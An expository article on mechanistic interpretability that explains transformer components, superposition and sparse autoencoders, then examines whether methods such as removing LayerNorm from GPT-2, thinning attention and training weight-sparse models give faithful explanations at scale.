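# Whether mechanistic interpretability scales to large models, and what the fragility of its methods implies

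## Why researchers alter or replace a network before studying it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network computes from its internal parts. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and an automatic training process sets the numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its behaviour. As Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The field grew out of work on image classifiers in the late 2010s and turned to language models after 2020. Much of its appeal lies in safety, because tests of a model's outputs can show that it has a capability but not that it lacks one, and researchers hope that examining its internal parts could show such an absence.

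Many of these researchers alter or replace a trained network before studying it. They cut parts out, train a special model that is easier to read, or fit a simpler network to imitate the original. A *transformation* is any such change or substitute made to help people understand how the network works. Transformations make the analysis tractable, but the resulting explanation may not apply to the network in use.

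### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. These scores are called logits, and a formula called the softmax turns them into probabilities.

Each token enters as a vector from a lookup table, the embedding. That vector is the first state of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. If x is the stream on entry to a layer, the layer computes

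y = x + Attention(x), and then z = y + MLP(y),

and passes z on. Layers only ever add, so the final vector is the embedding plus everything the layers wrote along the way. Researchers can therefore ask how much each part contributed to a given logit.

Attention heads move information between positions. GPT-2 small, the smallest model in a family OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. Each head has two separable functions. Its query and key matrices determine how strongly each position attends to itself and to each earlier position, and its value and output matrices determine what the head copies from those positions into the residual stream.

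The other half of a layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to produce the values of its hidden units, called *neurons*, which typically number four times the stream's dimensions. It then applies a nonlinear function to each value, commonly the ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, and multiplies the results by a second matrix to return to the stream's size.

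Before a block reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size. Most of this step is a fixed linear map, which researchers can merge into the next matrix. They can't merge the scaling factor because it depends on the vector itself, so the weight of any one contribution varies with everything else in the stream. Interpretability papers often leave normalisation out of their equations. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does so for clarity.

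### Features, circuits and interventions

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in German" or "this name has appeared before". In the easiest case, one neuron responds to one feature. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's parts and connections that produces a given behaviour.

Researchers interfere with parts of a network to find out which ones matter. *Ablation* means switching a part off by setting its output to zero, or fixing that output at its average value, to see what depends on it. The two methods can give different results because later parts of the network may rely on the average as a constant background, which setting the output to zero also removes. *Activation patching* is more selective. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces one part's output (its activation) with the value it took on another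 input, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. If the answer changes, that part carried information that distinguishes the two inputs. *Path patching* does the same along chosen connections only.

### Early results from small models

The first detailed accounts of transformers came from models that were small, simplified or both. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, and ignored normalisation. They found that one-layer models of this kind amount to tables of "skip-trigrams", in which an earlier token and the present token together raise the score of a possible next token. Errors could be predicted from the tables. A head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay", because it stores the link from "in" or "at" to "keep" separately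 from the link from "keep" to "mind" or "bay".

The two-layer models developed *induction heads*, which continue a sequence that has occurred before. A first-layer head records at each position which token came just before it. A second-layer head then attends to positions whose recorded predecessor matches the current token, and copies the token there. This worked even on repeated strings of random tokens, where the statistics of language don't help. The same team also reported induction heads in large models, but had much less success with MLPs, which hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

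Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did include an MLP. They trained a one-layer transformer, without normalisation, to add two numbers a and b modulo 113 (so that 112 + 2 gives 1), and worked out its whole algorithm. The network places each number on a circle, as sines and cosines at five frequencies. Its attention and MLP layers combine these by the school identities for the cosine and sine of a sum, and its output for each candidate answer c is close to a weighted sum of

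cos(w(a + b − c)), with w a multiple of 2π/113.

These waves all peak when c is the right answer and tend to cancel for other values of c. Strong checks supported this explanation. Ablating the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, whereas ablating all the others slightly improved it. When the team replaced the logits with the formula, the loss on test data fell. But the task has only 12,769 possible inputs, so the team could run all of them.

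*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a sequel, shows how much such success can depend on the analyst's tools. Multiplication modulo a prime had looked messier than addition, and earlier studies suggested that networks solve it by a less interpretable method. The paper attributes the apparent messiness to the wrong choice of coordinates. Every non-zero number modulo 113 is a power of one fixed base, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. A one-layer transformer's embedding becomes sparse under the transform suited to multiplication, and the network turns out to multiply by adding exponents.

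Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied an unsimplified model, GPT-2 small, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They asked how it completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They used path patching to work backwards from the logits and isolated a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. When every head outside the circuit was fixed at its average output, the margin between the right and wrong names was still 87% of its original size.

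This account is the most realistic of these early successes but also the least complete, and the team reported its gaps. When they knocked out all the name movers, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads produced the same effect once the usual ones were gone. A search for the most damaging test cases found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 on a margin of 3.56. The team also did not intervene on MLPs or normalisation, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first are knocked out.

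### Superposition and the turn to substitutes

Neurons were the obvious next unit to study, but in language models they proved hard to interpret because many are *polysemantic*, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The best-known explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. Earlier work had proposed the idea, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) set it out in full and showed that it happens in very small networks.

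A space of m dimensions can hold only m mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. A network can therefore represent more than m features by giving each its own direction. This causes some interference, in which one active feature looks like faint activity in others. If most features are absent from most inputs, they are rarely active together, and a nonlinear function can filter out the interference.

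In the simplest experiment the team trained a network to squeeze five features into two dimensions and recover them:

h = Wx, and then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

When all five features were usually present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, it never stored more than two. Other toy networks could also compute the absolute values of features stored in superposition. The researchers thought it very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks, and whether superposition is why neurons in large models are unreadable remains in dispute.

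But if the superposition hypothesis is right, studying individual neurons more patiently will not work, because neurons are the wrong units. The toy-model paper described three approaches: train models that have no superposition, find the feature directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two. The goal was a complete list of a model's features, which researchers might hope to use to argue that the model has no circuit for, say, deliberate deception. The first approach seemed likely to make models perform worse. The second leaves the model unchanged and turns the difficulty into dictionary learning, a known mathematical problem.

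The tool that came out of this second route is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the usual form. An encoder turns the activation x into a long list z of mostly zeros, and a decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂. Training minimises

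‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the first term penalises error and the second penalises using many items at once. Each item is a *latent*, which may or may not match a feature. The researcher now reads latents and not neurons, so a learned substitute stands between the researcher and the network, and the difference x − x̂ is what the substitute leaves out.

### Four kinds of transformation

Some researchers remove or thin out a part of a trained model that obstructs analysis, such as the normalisation steps, then retrain the model for a while to repair the damage. Others train a model from scratch to be easier to interpret, for example by forcing most of its weights to be zero. This second group studies a different model from the ones people use, so any conclusions about ordinary models are inferences.

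A third approach replaces activations or whole layers with learned dictionaries. These include SAEs and *transcoders*; a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input using a few latents. A network with some or all of its parts replaced in this way is called a *replacement model*. The fourth approach, *parameter decomposition*, splits the weights themselves into a sum of simple components, only a few of which are needed for any given input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) supports this approach by arguing that dictionaries have a different mathematical form from the network, which makes it hard to relate their latents to the parameters that do the computing.

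An exact transformation cannot mislead anyone about what a network does, because it changes the notation but not the function. For example, multiplying an attention head's value and output matrices together in advance leaves every logit the same. Much of the 2021 work on attention-only models consisted of such rewrites. However, they do not necessarily make the network easier to understand. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the exact table of one head's effects on the output has about 2.5 billion entries, which Elhage and colleagues conceded is too many for anyone to keep in mind.

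Approximate transformations give a shorter description of a network but introduce error. Editing a model, retraining one under constraints and fitting a dictionary all produce a different function from the original. Parameter decomposition is partly exact and partly approximate. Bushnaq and colleagues add a remainder term so that their components sum exactly to the original weights, and they approximate only when they switch off the components that seem unnecessary for a given input.

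### What "does it scale?" can mean

The question of whether mechanistic interpretability scales has at least three senses, and a method can do well on one and badly on another. The simplest sense is model size. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million latents on GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, so SAEs passed a serious test of size years ago.

Breadth is the share of a model's behaviour that the method explains. The GPT-4 dictionary covered the residual stream at one layer, which gives some information about what the model represents there but little about how it gets from prompt to answer. The GPT-2 circuit explains a mechanism from beginning to end, but only for sentences that researchers generated from 15 templates. Barez and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, while the behaviours that worry people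 unfold over many tokens.

Interpreting larger models also takes more compute and human labour. They need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and a person or automated system must work out what the latents and heads do. A method that takes months of expert attention per behaviour will not cover a frontier model, however well it runs on one.

### Measures of success and failure

*Cross-entropy loss* is the standard measure of how badly a language model predicts the next token. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that followed. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 25% would score about 1.39, and a perfect model would score 0.

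*L0* is the number of non-zero entries, which are active latents per token in a dictionary or non-zero weights in a sparse model. A low L0 leaves researchers fewer entries to examine but does not guarantee that those entries are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly and have no structure.

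*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation or substitute reflects what the original network computes. At a minimum, it must match the network's outputs. Bushnaq and colleagues also require that the output stay the same when any combination of the supposedly unimportant components is removed. If two components have opposite effects on the output that cancel out, removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removes them together would miss the effect each has alone.

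Gao and colleagues proposed *compute recovered* to make a substitute model's loss easier to interpret. It is the share of the original model's training compute that had been used when the original's loss matched the substitute's. Suppose a model's loss was 2.80 after 10% of its training compute and 2.50 at the end. If researchers run a substitute in its place and measure a loss of 2.80, the compute recovered is 10%, even though the loss rose by only 0.30.

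An older score compares the increase in loss from the substitute with the increase from setting the replaced activations to zero. If zeroing them raises the loss in the example to 10.00, the substitute recovers 7.20 of the 7.50 points lost and scores 96%. The GPT-4 dictionary similarly scores 98.2% on this measure but 10% on the newer one, compute recovered. That newer score is very sensitive to small increases in loss, because loss falls very slowly late in training. In the example, a substitute with a loss of 2.55, only 0.05 above the original, would lose half the compute. Comparisons between models also assume that both used their training compute about equally well.

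*Brittleness* is the tendency of a method's results to change or fail under small changes of seed (the random numbers that start a training run), data, settings or model. It differs from unfaithfulness, because a method can return the same wrong account every time, or it can return different accounts for two seeds, with both accounts reproducing the network's outputs. Changing the model alone can change the results. When Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they again found a small set of heads that directly affected the answer, but some of those heads did not attend to the two names.

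## Removing normalisation and thinning attention in trained models

The mildest transformations edit a trained model and then retrain it. Researchers have used this approach to remove normalisation steps and to thin the attention links between tokens. Each edited model starts from the original's weights and keeps most of its structure, so if any altered model can explain the original, these are good candidates.

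### Why normalisation obstructs analysis

GPT-2's normalisation step is LayerNorm. For a stream vector x it computes

LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β.

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean.

Everything here except the division by σ can merge exactly into the next operation, which multiplies the vector by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the algebra. Subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by a fixed matrix C, so with vectors written as rows,

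LN(x)W + b = (1/σ) xC diag(γ)W + (βW + b),

where diag(γ) is a matrix with γ along its diagonal. An analyst can compute C diag(γ)W and βW + b once and use them as the new weights and bias, and every logit stays the same.

The division by σ has to stay, and it makes each part's effect depend on what the others wrote. Suppose the stream contains only the outputs of two attention heads, which are perpendicular vectors of equal length, each with mean zero. Removing one head shrinks σ by a factor of √2, so the other head's effect on the next layer rises by 41%, although its output has not changed. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) points out that in a real model almost every part affects almost every later part in this way. Splitting such a network into separate paths and studying each one alone therefore requires approximation.

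The usual approximation is to record σ during a run and then treat it as a constant. Direct logit attribution, a standard way to measure how much each part contributed to a logit, divides what the part wrote by the recorded σ and multiplies by the output matrix. The part's direct effect is the change in the logit when the researcher subtracts the part's output from the final vector and recomputes σ. Baroni and colleagues compared the two measures for every attention head in GPT-2 small. On average they differed by 49% of the size of the direct effect, so the approximation poorly predicts the effect of removing a head's contribution.

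### Taking LayerNorm out of GPT-2

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, tried to make the approximation true by changing the model. The standard deviation σ varies little from text to text, which suggested replacing it with a fixed number σ̄, its average over many tokens:

FakeLN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ̄ + β.

This version is linear apart from a constant, so all of it merges into the neighbouring weights.

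Replacing σ with a constant average in every normaliser at once broke GPT-2 small. The loss either overflowed or stayed far above 20, and further training did not fix it. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8. The likely cause is that the first token of a text and the markers between texts have a much larger σ than other tokens. In GPT-2 medium, the first token's vector grows to a length of about 3,600, close to ten times that of other tokens. Dividing such a vector by a constant suited to ordinary tokens leaves it far too large for the next layer, and with every normaliser gone, no later step corrects the error.

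Removing one normaliser at a time gave the model a chance to recover. Baroni and colleagues refined this procedure and applied it to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They treated the normaliser before each attention block as two, one feeding the queries and keys and one feeding the values, because finer steps were more stable. For GPT-2 small the procedure ran as follows:

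1. Fine-tune the intact model for 20 steps, each on about half a million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.
2. Replace the normaliser before the first layer's MLP with FakeLN, fixing σ̄ at its current average. Train for two steps, do the same in the second layer, and continue to the last.
3. Repeat for the query-and-key normalisers, and then for the value normalisers with three steps between removals.
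4. Replace the final normaliser, which sits just before the output matrix, at step 104. Continue training to step 300.

That makes 37 removals. GPT-2 XL, with 48 layers, needed 145.

The loss typically jumped after a removal and then fell again as the model adjusted. The largest jumps came while the team was removing the MLP normalisers. The value normalisers caused a different problem, exploding gradients, in which the training updates grow out of control, and this ended some runs. To prevent such failures the team added a penalty to the training loss,

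λ × the average of (σ − σ̂)² over all tokens,

where σ̂ is the average σ of the ordinary tokens in the current batch and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty pushes the model to keep its vectors at similar sizes, so that one constant divisor suits them all. The team applied it only at the final normaliser, which every token's vector passes through.

The recipe is sensitive to model size. An early version without the penalty worked on GPT-2 small but failed on larger models, and even with the penalty, the large and XL models needed extensive and costly tuning.

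The losses on held-out OpenWebText were as follows. The control is a model that received the same fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorm.

| GPT-2 model | Steps | Original | Control | LayerNorm removed | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (124M) | 300 | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 500 | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 600 | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL (1.5B) | 800 | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

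The altered models do better than the originals on OpenWebText, but only because they were fine-tuned on it. They do slightly worse than the control, and longer fine-tuning did not close the gap. Even small differences in loss can matter. Heimersheim roughly estimated that a gap of 0.05 at the scale of GPT-2 small is equivalent to losing a fifth of the parameters.

GPT-2 XL has 12 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but needed only about 2.6 times as many training tokens. Baroni and colleagues take this sublinear growth as a sign that the method could scale to larger models. But the trend rests on four models from one family, and the token counts leave out the tuning runs. Computing time grew faster, from 1.5 to 26 GPU-hours, because each token takes more computation to process in a larger model. That is still little computation, so it does not explain why the method has stayed with GPT-2.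 Baroni and colleagues named more recent models as a next step, but two follow-ups from 2026, by Kanavalau and colleagues and by Somani, also used models of GPT-2's size or smaller.

### What removal makes easier

Removing LayerNorm reduced the error in direct logit attribution from 49% to 0%. The error had to disappear because a head's recorded contribution equals its direct effect once the last step is linear. The change is still useful, because researchers can now measure a head's direct effect on an answer without approximating.

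The same team expected an improvement in attribution patching and did not find one. Activation patching requires a separate run for every part a researcher wants to test. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an activation changes:

estimated effect = gradient × (activation on one input − activation on the other).

The method extrapolates in a straight line from one point, so its estimates are wrong wherever the network's response curves. Researchers had attributed much of this error to LayerNorm. However, on 480 prompts of the "Mary and John" type, the estimates were no more accurate in GPT-2 small with LayerNorm removed than in the control. The average improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. The obvious remaining candidates are the softmax in attention and the non-linear functions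 in the MLPs, which are still present after LayerNorm is removed.

Removing normalisation helps formal proof more clearly. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removed all 25 normalisers from a model the size of GPT-2 small that already had simplified attention and MLP functions. This raised the loss by 0.0087. With the final step now linear, a short formula gives the exact distance the last vector can move in any direction before the model's choice between two tokens flips. In a small test model, the proof method could always decide whether an answer was stable when there was no normaliser, but often could not when the model kept one designed for verification.

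### The failure of GPT-2 XL

Baroni and colleagues also tested their models on The Pile, a large mixed collection that includes computer code and legal documents. Mean loss was 2.44 for the original GPT-2 XL and 130.22 for the altered one. Their median losses were much closer, at 1.01 and 1.09, and even the 99.9% ranges of their losses looked similar.

Three sequences out of 10,000 account for the difference: a court opinion, a passage containing Go code, and a C++ header file. In each, the high loss began just after a line break, at a form feed, a tab or another line break. The team found that these characters or combinations were missing from the fine-tuning data. In the Go code, the loss was 51 at the first tab. It reached 599,915 on a pair of brackets later in the sequence and stayed extremely high after that. The highest loss on a single token across the three sequences was about 5 million.

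Ordinary prediction errors don't produce losses this large, which require the model to assign the correct token a logit hundreds of thousands below the highest one. A final LayerNorm prevents this in practice by rescaling the last vector to a standard size, which limits how far apart the logits can be. Once a constant scale factor replaces it, a very large vector can push the logits that far apart.

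Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, analysed why the final normaliser differs from the others. While it is present, lengthening the last vector does not change the output, so training does not encourage longer vectors. Without it, lengthening the vector reduces the loss whenever the correct token has the highest logit. If that token leads by a margin m and has probability p, the loss falls at a rate of at least (1 − p)m per unit of proportional lengthening. Training therefore keeps inflating the logits. The penalty that Baroni and colleagues used does not fully prevent this, because its target is the current batch's average, which can drift upwards.

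Their alternative replaces each normaliser with a blend,

g × LayerNorm + (1 − g) × fixed scaling,

and lowers g smoothly from 1 to 0 in all the chosen normalisers together. So a model can lose many normalisers simultaneously if the change is gradual. The safer version keeps the final normaliser. The full version removes that one too, and adds a penalty that holds the last vector near a fixed size. On The Pile, GPT-2 XL had a loss of 2.53 under the first version and 2.65 under the second, against 2.47 for the control. This suggests that the collapse came from the particular procedure and was not an unavoidable result of removing normalisation. Kanavalau and colleagues still leave open how well their models cope with outliers and unfamiliar text.

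Average loss was a poor measure of these failures. On OpenWebText, the GPT-2 XL that fails on The Pile has a lower loss (2.505) than either of the more robust versions (2.514 and 2.531). Baroni and colleagues also reported results on a filtered version of The Pile, which excludes sequences containing tokens that OpenWebText lacks. The altered XL model is only 0.025 worse than the original on this version, but the filter removes the kind of text on which the model fails. The unfiltered mean, in contrast, makes the model look useless, although almost every individual prediction is normal. A different sample of 10,000 sequences might have contained none of the three failures, in which case the mean would not have revealed the problem.

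The smaller models gave a warning that removal could improve with scale on the usual test while getting worse on less familiar text. From GPT-2 small to medium to large, the gap to the control grew from 0.034 to 0.083 to 0.127 on the unfiltered Pile, even though it shrank from 0.067 for small to 0.014 for large on OpenWebText. A fair evaluation of a transformation should report the extremes as well as the mean, and should use text unlike the text used for fine-tuning.

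### Cutting most of the attention links

The softmax in attention gives every available position some positive weight, so each head takes in a little information from all of them. A researcher who wants to know where a head got its information has to decide which weights are small enough to ignore.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrained existing models so that most links carry nothing at all. They gave each link a gate. For the link from token i back to token j, the gate Aᵢⱼ is 1 with probability sigmoid(qᵢ · kⱼ) and 0 otherwise, where qᵢ is the first token's query vector, kⱼ is the second's key vector, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. With Q, K and V holding the queries, keys and values, and d the length of a key, the head then computes

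[A ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ/√d)] V.

A closed gate blocks a link completely. The gates act after the softmax, so the remaining weights need not add up to 1, and a head can output zero when it has no useful output to give. The formula is otherwise the same as ordinary attention, so the model can start from its existing weights.

Training minimises the expected number of open gates on the condition that the loss stays at or below a target τ. In practice the team alternated between adjusting the weights to reduce

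(expected number of open gates) + λ(loss − τ)

and adjusting λ. When the loss is below the target, λ falls and closing gates takes priority. When the loss exceeds the target, λ rises and the model recovers its predictions first. The pressure to close gates therefore keeps increasing until the model has used up its allowance. A further term in the training loss keeps the new model's predictions close to the original's.

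GPT-2 small kept 0.22% of its attention links, fewer than ten per head on a 64-token text. OLMo-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, kept 0.44%. The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2 (originally 3.48) and 2.29 for OLMo (originally 2.25), and both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. OLMo also kept most of its scores on standard benchmarks. Thinning attention was much slower than removing LayerNorm, taking 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo on a single high-end GPU.

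To see whether circuits became simpler, the team ranked heads and links by how much patching each one changed the answer. They then added components to the circuit in ranked order, freezing the rest, until it explained 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. For copying a repeated string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 heads and the sparse one needed 9, most of them recognisable induction heads. On the other tasks, which included the "Mary and John" sentences and completing the documentation of a Python function, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. The drop in links is partly a result of the sparse model having under half a percent of its links to begin with. The much smaller drop in heads is better evidence of simpler mechanisms. Sparse attention also simplifies attribution graphs, because fewer heads carry each influence from one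 latent to another.

The short training sequences are a serious caveat. GPT-2 was trained on sequences of 64 tokens and OLMo on sequences of 512, a quarter of the 2,048 it was built for. A head that fetches information from a thousand tokens back is of no use in such sequences, so training can close its gates without raising the loss. The short context also makes prediction harder for the original model, which is probably why GPT-2's starting loss is 3.48 here and about 3.1 in the LayerNorm experiments.

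In a preliminary test, Draye and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B on sequences of 8,192 tokens. The model kept about 0.4% of its links. Its accuracy in long texts was 0.919 at finding facts and 0.922 at finding passkeys, compared with 0.918 and 0.925 for an ordinary fine-tuned copy. These results are encouraging about performance, but the researchers did not examine whether the circuits for such tasks are readable.

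Larger models tolerate another kind of sparse attention, which skips links to save computing time and needs no retraining. *The Sparse Frontier* (2025) covers such methods in models of 4 to 72 billion parameters, on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. The most aggressive settings keep a twentieth of the links, over ten times the share Draye and colleagues kept. Size alone does not seem to rule out thinning attention, but thinning it enough to make circuits small has so far required retraining, which Barez and colleagues list as the method's primary limitation.

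### Does the altered model still explain the original?

There is some reason to expect that the modified model keeps the original's mechanisms. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning mainly strengthened mechanisms that a model already had. Removing LayerNorm takes few steps and leaves the heads and neurons in the same places. But ordinary fine-tuning does not remove a component the model was using, and several results suggest that this difference matters.

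The clearest example concerns "confidence neurons", a few neurons in GPT-2's last MLP. They write large vectors in directions that the output matrix maps close to zero, so they barely favour any token over another. They act through the final LayerNorm, where a larger vector means a larger σ, which shrinks all the logits and makes the model less certain. Baroni and colleagues found the same top three neurons, with the same characteristic weights, in the original GPT-2 medium and in the altered version without LayerNorm. Ablating them made the original's predictions noticeably more confident but had no effect on the altered model's. A researcher who studied only the altered model would conclude that these neurons are useless, which is true of that model but not of the original. The altered models are also overconfident in general, and the loss of these neurons' effect doesn't fully explain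 why.

This also weakens Baroni and colleagues' broader conclusion, based on the small rise in loss, that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. They showed that GPT-2 can learn to work without LayerNorm, but the original model does depend on it, since replacing every σ with a constant, without retraining, breaks the model.

Making attention sparse changes a model more than removing normalisation does. Draye and colleagues found that 40–50% of the most important heads for the same task matched before and after. The overlap among individual links was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for randomly paired heads. They set out to reorganise the computation rather than preserve it, so they do not regard this as a failure. But the low overlap means that a circuit from the sparse model is at most a hypothesis about the original. The original GPT-2 may need dozens of heads to copy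 a letter, even though the retrained model has a nine-head circuit for it.

Retraining can also move a mechanism without visibly changing behaviour. Somani replaced attention heads in a tiny model with short symbolic programs, then retrained the model to restore its answers. This worked, but the model had learned to bypass the programs. When Somani changed the training to make the programs necessary, the mechanism moved to another head. The full-sized model had a backup route even before retraining. With two important heads removed, it still chose the right closing quotation mark on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts. Therefore, even a perfect match between two models' outputs does not establish that they produce those outputs in the same way.

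A simplified model can also match the original on familiar inputs but not on others. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) examines simplified versions of small transformers trained on nested brackets and on code. These versions matched the originals well on data like the training data but less well on tests of generalisation. Sometimes only the original generalised, and sometimes only the simplified version did. Somani had a similar problem finding a circuit that picks the right closing bracket. One candidate was perfect on the 256 prompts used to find it but wrong on 9 of 256 new ones. Only a circuit with all 144 heads passed the final test.

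The practical remedy is to treat the altered model as a source of hypotheses and test each one on the original with the same ablations and patches. This is straightforward for LayerNorm removal because every head has an obvious counterpart. Testing on the original brings back the approximations that the edit was meant to avoid, but only for checking one claim at a time. Somani instead proved properties of a circuit that closes quotation marks, but only after removing LayerNorm and replacing an attention head with a program. Somani states that the proof covers this constructed model on 1,280 listed prompts, not the model it came from. The resulting circuit roughly resembles one that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) found in a model trained with mostly zero weights (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*), which hints that different networks may solve this task in similar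 ways.

The problem would disappear if developers deployed the altered model. They have a modest incentive to do so, since Kanavalau and colleagues measured up to 18% faster text generation in a 30-million-parameter model after removing its internal normalisers. However, Heimersheim considers a loss penalty of 0.05 significant by modern standards and does not expect developers to drop LayerNorm from production models. On that view, the altered GPT-2 is worth studying for its own sake, because fully explaining any capable language model would be a major success, and any insights that carried over to larger models would be a bonus.

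## Training models with mostly zero weights

Some researchers train a model from scratch under constraints meant to keep it readable, instead of untangling a finished one. An early attempt changed a single function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual nonlinear function in the MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x),

where x holds the values of a layer's neurons. The softmax makes neurons compete. If four neurons have the values 4, 1, 1 and 1, their outputs are about 3.5, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, which discourages the network from spreading one feature over many neurons. In blinded tests, more neurons seemed to match a concept that people could recognise, at little or no cost to performance. But *Softmax Linear Units* also reported evidence that the change hid other features and made them even harder to read. The losing neurons' values are small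 but not zero, so later layers can still use them. Some of the interference between features had apparently moved to where researchers were not looking.

Setting weights to exactly zero is a stricter constraint than making activations sparse, because a missing connection cannot carry even a faint signal. Leo Gao of OpenAI distinguishes the two in a post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Sparse activations mean that each feature is active only occasionally, while sparse weights also ensure that most features are not connected to each other.

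### How the training and pruning work

In a 2025 paper, Gao and colleagues trained weight-sparse transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code written by larger language models. After every training step, they kept the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. Over the first half of training, they steadily reduced the share of weights allowed to be non-zero, from all of them to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The limit also covered embeddings and biases. In most places, only a quarter of activations could be non-zero.

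A neuron with only a few connections can read from only a few channels, or coordinates, of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many channels does little to help the model. The team left one part dense, a table of how strongly each token predicts the next, because it is easy to interpret and the sparse weights then don't need to memorise common pairs.

To find circuits, the team wrote 20 tasks, each with two candidate next tokens. One asks whether a string should end with a single or a double quote. Another asks whether ".add" or "+=" should follow a variable, which depends on whether the variable holds a set or a string. A pruning procedure then learns an on/off switch for every *node*, meaning a neuron, an attention channel, or a channel that a layer reads from or writes to. Nodes that are switched off stay at their average activation over the training data. The procedure minimises

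task loss + α × (number of nodes kept),

where α sets the price of a node. The team then takes the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

The main measure of a circuit's size is its number of *edges*, the non-zero weights that connect its nodes. On average across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

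### Closing a string with nine edges

The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works on tokens that join a bracket to an opening quote, `("` or `('`.

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects quotes and is positive for both tokens. A second neuron classifies them, with a positive value for the double quote and a negative value for the single quote.
2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant q, so the attention on position j is proportional to exp(q × kⱼ), where kⱼ is the key at that position. Attention therefore concentrates on the opening quote.
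3. The head copies the classifier's value to the last position. A positive value favours a closing double quote and a negative value favours a single one.

The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. With so few edges, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find this circuit by following its connections, without any examples of the task. They also tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value across all the training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for removing the query. Treating the query as constant is therefore a good approximation, but it misses some of what the query does elsewhere.

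### Counting brackets

A second task is to close a flat list with "]" and a nested list with "]]". The circuit first detects opening brackets. One attention head then averages the detector's output by attending equally to all the tokens so far, and a second head compares this average with a threshold to determine whether the list is nested.

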